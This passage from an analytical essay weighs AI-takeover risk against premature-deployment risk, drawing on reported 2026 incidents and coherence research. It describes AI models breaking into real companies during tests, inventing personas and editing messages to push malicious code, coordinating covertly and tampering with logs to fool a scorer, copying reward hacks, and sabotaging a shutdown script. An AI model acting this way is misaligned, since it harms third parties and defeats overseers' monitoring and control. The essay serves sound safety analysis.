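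In the third case, every AI does what its lawful owner wants, developers test each one properly, and no system tries to seize power. Over 30 years, most people lose their jobs and then any means of influencing the AIs' owners. Better alignment to the owners or more careful testing would not have prevented this. Laws that spread ownership widely, or gave citizens a secure claim on the income from AI, might have, if governments had passed them while they still needed their citizens' work and taxes. Neither main account covers this case. Critics of the idea of gradual disempowerment would call it a concentration of power, since the owners are still human, but calling it that would not help people regain their lost influence.

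## What each account predicts, and what the incidents of 2026 show

We need to choose between the two accounts before a catastrophe happens. They predict different things about the smaller failures that would come first, and in 2026 several AI developers and a government institute published detailed records of such failures. The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether evidence from before a catastrophe could help to choose between the accounts.

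| Question | Takeover account | Premature-deployment account | Does early evidence help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the harm begin? | In training or internal use | Wherever people give AI access to something important | A little, since internal use can be premature too |
| How capable is the system? | Good enough to win power against resistance | Anywhere from mediocre to expert | Yes, if a weaker model with the same access does less harm, or just as much |
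| Does it hide its actions? | Yes, once it understands that people would stop it | Not usually, though people may fail to look | Yes if someone finds concealment; much less if nobody does |
| Do warning shots come first? | Perhaps from weaker systems, while stronger ones wait | Yes, probably many | A little |
| How fast does the harm spread? | Slowly or unnoticed, then beyond control | In minutes or over months | Hardly |
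| Can people reverse it? | No, because the AI resists | Usually, unless it starts a war or people depend on the system too heavily | Yes, if the AI resists or accepts correction |
| Do more capable models make it more likely? | Yes, unless alignment improves faster | Less likely for the same access, but people may grant more | Yes, over several generations of models |

The most useful comparisons hold access constant. Researchers can put a weaker and a stronger model in the same situation and see which does more harm, or correct a model and see whether it complies. Comparing speed is much less useful, because a takeover could take days or decades, and a common-mode failure minutes or months.

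### How far an observation should move the odds

An observation favours one account only if it was more likely under that account than under the other. The new odds between the accounts are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities. If an event had a 40% chance under the takeover account and a 20% chance under the premature-deployment account, the ratio is two. Someone who began at even odds would then favour takeover by two to one, or about 67 to 33. Someone who began at 90 to 10 in favour of premature deployment would still favour it, by about 82 to 18.

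If the event had an 80% chance under both accounts, it should not change anyone's odds on which account is right, or how they divide the risk of catastrophe between the two routes, however alarming it was. It might still be a reason to raise their estimate of the total risk.

Related incidents are also weaker evidence than independent ones. Four independent events, each twice as likely under one account as under the other, would move even odds to 16 to 1. If a single mistake caused all four, they are closer to one event, and the odds should end up nearer 2 to 1.

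### Why good behaviour may prove little

MIRI warns that a misaligned AI with no real chance of taking over may behave just as well as a reliable one. A record of good behavior can therefore be equally likely under both accounts.

How much a clean test record proves depends on whether the AI can recognise tests. An AI that spots every test will pass all of them, whatever its goals. If an AI instead misses one test in a hundred, and misbehaves whenever it does, its chance of passing 1,000 tests is only about one in 23,000, so a clean record over that many tests would be strong evidence against this kind of AI. This reasoning fails for a patient AI, which would behave well even in a test it mistook for real life if the opportunity was too small to be worth the risk.

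Models increasingly recognise tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how this made it hard for Anthropic's researchers to tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was aligned or only performed well when it guessed that someone was watching. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) cites newer figures from Anthropic. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked the model's internal awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little idea whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

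An AI's belief that it is being tested could make it behave better or worse. The usual worry is that an AI behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. But in several of the incidents of 2026, models did harm after convincing themselves that a real situation was a test.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It found some in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an AI must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had run them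 without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its public models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. The search behind that report had missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

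| Model | What it did | How the incident ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's system after accidentally making its own target unreachable | It used up its computing budget, after eight failed attempts to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
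| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed it | The library removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's application | It stopped when it realised that the company was real |

Anthropic identified two faults: biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Mythos 5 showed both most severely. When separate copies of it examined each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real.

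To test whether a false belief had caused the behaviour, researchers replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and changed the information it was given. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. Telling the model outright that the target was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when given immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier.

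A model that obeys a reminder but ignores it three steps later is not safe to leave alone for a day's work. But it doesn't behave like an AI with a fixed secret plan either, which would have little reason to obey the reminder at all. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence of the break-ins, no coordination between copies of Claude and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise, which hints that it sometimes withheld its concerns.

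Anthropic then built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because another AI was adjusting the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that the setting was simulated.

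The search has a weakness too, because Anthropic relied on Claude models to check Claude models. In a later trial, one of Anthropic's monitors, also a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The large search may have used different instructions, but similar reasoning could have caused it to miss other cases.

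Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is based solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. For now, nearly all the public evidence about the four break-ins comes from Anthropic, whose models carried them out.

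### How each account explains the break-ins

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the summer. In July Anthropic considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September the company called Claude's actions misaligned and said it had relied too heavily in July on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic still thought proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

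Defenders of the premature-deployment account can point to that last judgement. People gave the models access by mistake and did not notice for months, and the models got in by basic, well-known methods. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise treats the incidents as a problem with how companies obtain their tests from suppliers, rather than as four separate failures by models. The systems were also far from superintelligent. In June, METR (2026) had judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

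Defenders of the takeover account can point to what the models did once they had access. Mythos 5 had a small, temporary goal, yet it looked for email accounts, a phone number and money because each would help it get past the next obstacle. This is a small, real example of instrumental convergence. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and its researchers could not find a single root cause afterwards. They did find that training can make a model behave worse. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the company, but a model deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs.

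Each side is right about part of the cause, since neither an open connection nor a reckless model would have been enough alone. The models were reckless but had no secret goal, so Barak's term "bounded misalignment" describes their behaviour well.

Comparing weaker and stronger models gives better evidence. Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models in the July report, and Anthropic judged that its break-in had the most serious impact, including access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. A less capable model with the same access failed at least as badly, which counts towards premature deployment under the rough test for mixed cases. In the simulated exercises, the rate of severe harm did not rise steadily with capability either. Opus 4.7 caused severe harm in 22% of runs, Mythos 5 in 82%, and Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight models tested, in 33%. In another set of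 simulations, which tempted models to leave a closed environment, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave in 70% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

On their own, the four incidents only modestly favour the premature-deployment account. They involve the same supplier and the same kind of mistake, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent cases would be. Newer models have improved, but they have also become better at recognising tests, which makes the improvement weaker evidence.

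### Deception and cooperation in other tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded behaviour that Anthropic had not found in its four cases. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

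In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm. Mythos 5 can therefore deceive people and hide what it has done, even though it did neither in the break-in that Anthropic studied.

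The test was partly to blame, because in a number of runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But AISI reports similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its victims were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

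*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged this conduct severe. However, Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed that they were being tested, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026). This is again the problem of telling hidden misalignment from honest reliability, and more tests of the same kind are unlikely to settle it.

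The OpenAI case supports the takeover account more than any other incident of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model for internal use only. Many copies of it were working on separate cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI had not given them internet access or any way to communicate, but they found ways to get both. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an independent investigation by METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own work so that the automatic scorer would accept their cheating. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that agents posted more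 than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

Anthropic found no concealment or coordination in its four incidents, and no goals beyond the task. The OpenAI case showed some evidence of all three. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and gathered access and login details that might help the group. Others recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The attack gained the group nothing. Most agents already had the right answer, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had got it.

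The circumstances also fit the premature-deployment account. The agents mostly discussed exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they had no good way to give up. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. In a later experiment, the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. Even so, secret cooperation and tampering with records are more surprising if the main danger is ordinary error. A reader who starts at even odds and judges this behaviour twice as likely under the takeover account should move to about 67 to 33 in favour of that account. An equally strong update towards premature deployment from Anthropic's four cases would roughly cancel this one.

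The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, which The Indian Express described as the first known breakout by Google's AI. These cases show that the problem extends beyond one or two developers, but a break-in alone is something both accounts would predict.

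### How useful the warning shots were

OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot". But a warning helps only if the people who can act on it notice.

Several people had a chance to notice earlier. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the software service that hosted the board. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not realise that agents were cooperating. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and tests resumed. Agents had created a new board by 8 July, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

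Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed in its records for about seven months. Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until the company contacted them in July. AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of an alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the agents. A harmful incident can therefore leave clear evidence without alerting anyone.

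Once they understood what had happened, all three organisations tightened their controls. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind, and Anthropic paused some tests and training. This response was better than a defender of the takeover account might have feared, but some of the repairs may not fix the underlying cause. For example, closing an internet connection prevents one kind of break-in but doesn't correct biased reasoning, whose origin Anthropic still cannot fully explain.

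These warnings also come from AI that could not have won a conflict with humanity. They count against the idea that the first sign of misalignment will be a catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence about whether a stronger AI would wait until it could win, because a model that was waiting would not cause incidents like these. If future models cause fewer incidents, it will matter a great deal whether they have become better behaved or more careful to hide their misalignment.

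### Failures in ordinary use, and cheating that spreads

Tests with the safeguards removed are a poor guide to how AI will behave for most users. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But an agent did something comparable outside any test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure them into accepting the code. Anthropic's alignment researchers call the case a real-world warning sign.

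The harm was small and the agent acted in full view, which fits the premature-deployment account well. The agent needed only the ability to submit code and publish text, which almost anyone could have given it. But it also put pressure on a person who stood in its way, as Mythos 5 did with its invented identities. Both were trying to get a piece of code accepted, so neither needed an ambitious goal to turn against someone.

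One badly behaved agent can also influence others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code designed only to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

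When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, but a single accepted cheat also raised the rate from 9% to 86% in an older OpenAI model.

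Rejecting cheats did not stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it, still cheated. Cheating could also carry over to a second problem in the same conversation. Even though the record for that problem was empty, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

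Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is another way AI systems can fail together, besides the shared trigger in the 10,000 hospitals example. Vaid's agents shared a model but rarely cheated when working alone. Their failures became correlated because they could read each other's work. A company that tested its agents one at a time could measure a failure rate of 7% and then see most of a team break the same rule.

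The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Behavior also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model much more willing than an OpenAI model to copy cheating, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

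Defenders of the takeover account could read the results as a sign that misaligned agents can join forces without a leader or a plan, as many did in the OpenAI case. But Vaid's agents also gave up cheating easily. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one honest agent posted a warning, and only two after a second warning. An AI determined to take power would not abandon its plan because another agent pointed out the rules.

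## Whether AI errors are consistent or random

The takeover account assumes an AI that persistently pursues a wrong goal, since seizing power would take many steps toward the same end. An AI whose mistakes differ from one attempt to the next could still do terrible damage, but the result would look more like an industrial accident than a takeover. Researchers can already test part of this difference by giving a model the same task many times and checking whether it makes the same mistakes.

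### The hot mess hypothesis

In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of a misaligned superintelligence rely on an unstated assumption that a very intelligent AI will also be "supercoherent", meaning it will pursue one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Humans seem to be the cleverest animals, yet they have conflicting aims and constantly undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" hypothesis was that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

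He tested it on 14 acquaintances who had studied neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Among AI models, among living creatures and among organisations, the entities that the first group ranked as smarter were the ones that the second group ranked as less coherent.

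The survey measured opinions, and the people who ranked coherence disagreed widely. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot and suggested that people may mistake a plan they can't follow for confusion. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

He also accepted that a less coherent agent could be more effective. An agent's effectiveness depends roughly on its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. To use invented figures, an agent that coherently applies 50% of its 10 units of ability puts five units toward its goal, while one that applies only 20% of its 100 units puts in 20. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub therefore prefers to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

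### Splitting an error into two parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the five researchers, who did the work through an Anthropic fellowship programme in summer 2025. They used a standard statistical formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the fraction of the model's total error that comes from variance, so it ranges from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

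Suppose that the correct answer to a question is 10.

| The model's answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 and 12 alternately | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 and 14 alternately | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The model that always answers 12 and the one that alternates between 8 and 12 are equally wrong, but averaging many answers would correct only the alternating one. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

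Most of their tasks do not have numerical answers, so they needed other measures of distance.

| Task | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct option, averaged over attempts | Divergence between the correct answer and the model's average answer | Average divergence between the model's average answer and each attempt |
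| Coding tasks checked by automatic tests | Share of tests failed | (1 − pass rate)², averaged over the tests | Pass rate × (1 − pass rate), averaged over the tests |
| Open-ended safety questions | Not defined | Not defined | Average squared distance between each answer and the average answer, after software turns the text into lists of numbers |

"Divergence" here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The researchers calculate the average answer to a multiple-choice question as a geometric mean. They average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave each option, convert the results back and rescale them to add up to one. They also tried the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities, and found the same general pattern.

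The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The coding tasks came from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software faults. The safety questions covered topics such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The largest Qwen3 model in the study has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Each model normally attempted each question at least 30 times.

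### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This happened in every task and with every leading model they tested, and they call it their most robust finding. They show the size of the effect mostly in graphs and give few numbers.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty alone might have produced the pattern. To check this, the researchers divided each model's attempts at the same question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

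Long reasoning may still be a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause, because a model that gets confused early may reason for longer. Another experiment supports this explanation, since error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers used the developers' settings to give models a larger reasoning budget. A customer who sees an agent take unusually long over a familiar task therefore has some reason to distrust the result, but not to forbid long reasoning.

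Model size had no consistent effect on how incoherent errors were. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

Hägele and colleagues studied goal-seeking under controlled conditions by training small models, with between 47,000 and five million parameters, to imitate an optimiser. An optimiser is a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

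If this held for advanced AI, it would contradict the fear that AI becomes good at pursuing goals before it acquires the right one. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the small models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. This objection is strong because the training data contained only one goal. The experiment's models were also thousands of times smaller than the largest Qwen3 model, which is itself small by 2026 standards.

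In the clearest numerical result, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers in a group, so averaging 32 of them removed about 97% of it, while the bias stayed the same. For the example model that alternates between 10 and 14, this would reduce error incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03. Averaging doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a company's database. The researchers expect other ways of correcting errors to help, but point out that many real actions are irreversible.

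### A ratio that can rise as models improve

In ordinary English, a person who gives the right answer 999 times and the wrong one once is not incoherent, but this measure would give them an incoherence score of almost 1, because their few errors all depart from their usual, correct answer. One of the researchers, replying to the LessWrong critique, agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and revised it. Both texts now refer to incoherence in errors.

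Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem in the multiple-choice measure. When each attempt is a single letter, the geometric mean gives nearly all the weight to the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, the measured bias is close to zero and the formula counts every error as variance. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented results and found that a model that is right eight times in nine scores 1.000, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine and the right answer once scores 0.125.

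The score for a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. In an invented example, two models answer each of ten questions nine times.

| Model | Results | Departures from its usual answer | Wrong answers | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Five questions always wrong in the same way, five right six times in nine | 15 | 60 | About 0.25 |
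| Stronger | Nine questions always right, one right eight times in nine | 1 | 1 | About 1 |

The stronger model changes its answer once in 90 attempts and the weaker one 15 times, yet the stronger model scores four times as high. Similarly, the coding measure equals the pass rate for a single test, so a model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9 and one that fails nine times in ten scores 0.1.

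Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 results, including how often two attempts at the same question disagreed. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures. The same was true on GPQA. This undermines the paper's claim that larger models become more erratic on hard questions, which was already its weakest finding. Even by the original measure, Gemma 3's errors became less incoherent as the models got larger in four of the five difficulty groups, according to the LessWrong critique.

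This criticism is less of a problem for the finding about length. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about for longest, so a score that simply increased with accuracy would tend to be lower on those questions, but it was higher. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results could also have an explanation unrelated to the models. For example, the questions that take longest may be those with several tempting wrong answers. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question addresses much of this concern, but confusion could still cause both the length and the errors.

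Even if measured perfectly, error incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how large the bias is. A model with bias² of 2 and variance of 98 has an error incoherence of 0.98. A model with bias² of 1 and variance of 1 has an error incoherence of 0.5, even though it has half as much consistent error. Anyone worried about a wrong goal therefore needs to know the bias itself and whether it is large enough to matter.

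### Why exam questions reveal little about goals

Measuring bias requires a correct answer to compare with, so Hägele and colleagues chose examinations and software tests. They acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals. An AI that planned to betray its developers later would have good reason to answer science questions correctly, and its plan would not add to the measured bias or variance.

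Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive AI fits the framework, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted and so would show up as bias. That is true if researchers test the AI in a situation where it acts on its goal. MIRI worries that no such situation will arise until the AI can take over.

Varied behaviour can also serve a constant goal. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably because predictable players lose, and a reader of the LessWrong critique observed that the measure could count such a strategy as noise. An AI that tried persuasion in one attempt and hacking in another might look erratic even if it had the same aim both times.

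The opposite mistake is also possible, because the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction after hours of work, neglect to check something it could easily have checked, or understand the situation and make a bad choice. Researchers could tell these apart by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by prompting the agent to ask for more information, and seeing which failures disappear. The reminder stopped Mythos 5 far more often when it came immediately before the decision, which suggests that forgetting contributed to its recklessness.

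*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes another failure that standard tests can miss. A model's answers may be consistent with one another and pass its checks while gradually drifting from reality, for instance after a series of updates. Checkers would see this as growing bias if they had current facts to compare the answers with, but a hospital or bank often validates a system once and then assumes it stays reliable. Kinne cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices that had not gone through clinical trials were overrepresented among those recalled, so the study may reflect poor initial testing more than gradual drift. Kinne also has an interest in the problem, having founded a company with a method for detecting such drift. Still, the warning against basing policy on consistency scores alone is sound.

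Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Language models produce one step after another and do not naturally pursue a fixed objective, and systems that do are extremely rare among all those that work this way. According to the LessWrong critique, systems that can write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Developers don't choose a system at random, and they now train hard for success at long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein responded that this training reduces both consistent and random errors without favouring either, so the mix that remains is still worth measuring.

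### Tests on newer models

The leading models in the original study date from summer 2025 or earlier, and AI can now work alone for much longer. In October 2026, Graham and colleagues published a different test of 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model each of 175 questions 20 times. Another AI then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once.

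They chose short, clear questions to rule out two innocent reasons for inconsistency: a question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the options. In an earlier experiment, models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish their work, which looked like a wish to survive. When other researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, most of the resistance disappeared. Similar doubts apply to an example in the *Hot Mess* paper, where Sonnet 4 changed its answer to a question about disconnection almost every time.

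On the new questions, the models' answers expressed an average of only about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 of a model's answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions, depending on the model. The models rarely contradicted themselves when asked, for instance, what they would do if they could copy themselves beyond their developers' control.

This doesn't refute the finding about long tasks, because the questions were short, the models had no tools, and most of those able to reason at length had that ability switched off. Graham and colleagues also say that a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent, since their test catches only obvious contradictions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which tested agents, found that larger models were often less consistent from one run to the next. Models may well give consistent opinions in conversation and still behave erratically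 after hours of work.

Models that researchers had trained to misbehave were much less consistent. One version of GPT-4.1, trained to write insecure code, gave about 2.4 different positions per question, and when asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, much as medical researchers use mice. If the stand-ins have no stable character, they are poor evidence about an AI that steadily pursues a wrong goal, and experiments on them support the takeover account less than they seem to. Graham and colleagues restored consistency in the models where they tried mixing ordinary examples into the training, so better stand-ins may be possible.

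### Accidents, takeovers and reward hacking

For the takeover account, the *Hot Mess* results are weak evidence against the expectation that today's models are usually following some other stable goal when they fail at hard tasks. We can infer much less from them about an AI capable of taking over, because the measure covers only failures and a takeover would be a long task that succeeded. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of a fatal random error. The plan has a 37% chance of success. If the errors become ten times as rare, the chance rises to 90%, even though every remaining error is still random.

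In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein wrote that people should worry more about the dangerous kind of misalignment if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. Larger models are already more consistent by the measures that Graham and colleagues prefer. Much of this may only mean that larger models know more answers, so it is not yet a strong warning sign, but it makes the original hypothesis somewhat less reassuring.

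The evidence gives more support to the premature-deployment account, because that account predicts erratic errors in long tasks and companies are giving agents longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. But random errors are less likely than consistent ones to cause a common-mode failure, in which many copies of a model go wrong together.

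Hägele and colleagues conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. Reward hacking is when an AI earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, like the simulated boat that circled to hit the same blocks. They divide bias into departures from the training objective and flaws in the objective itself, much as MIRI separates inner from outer alignment. As models become more capable, these departures should shrink, and so should variance. But greater capability will not repair a badly chosen objective, because the AI only becomes better at pursuing it.

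The inference is reasonable for setting priorities, but it depends little on the disputed measurements and does not refute all of the takeover account. An AI that faithfully learned a badly chosen objective would pursue it consistently, and would have the same reasons to gain power as one that acquired a wrong goal by chance. Hägele and colleagues disagree with MIRI mainly about where the wrong goal would come from. They worry more about goals that developers reward by mistake, while MIRI considers accidental goals the more fundamental problem.

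## Which route experts think most likely

Experiments and incidents only partly settle which account is more likely, so several groups of researchers have asked experts for their judgement. The answers depend heavily on which experts replied, how bad an outcome they were asked to imagine and which options they could choose.

In August 2020 three researchers sent a survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% among possible explanations, so they were estimating each route's share of the risk, not its probability. The survey offered five scenarios and an "other" option. In three of the scenarios, misaligned AI took control of the future, either through a sudden takeover by a superintelligence or through one of the two failures that Christiano describes in *What failure looks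 like*. The other two scenarios were war and deliberate misuse.

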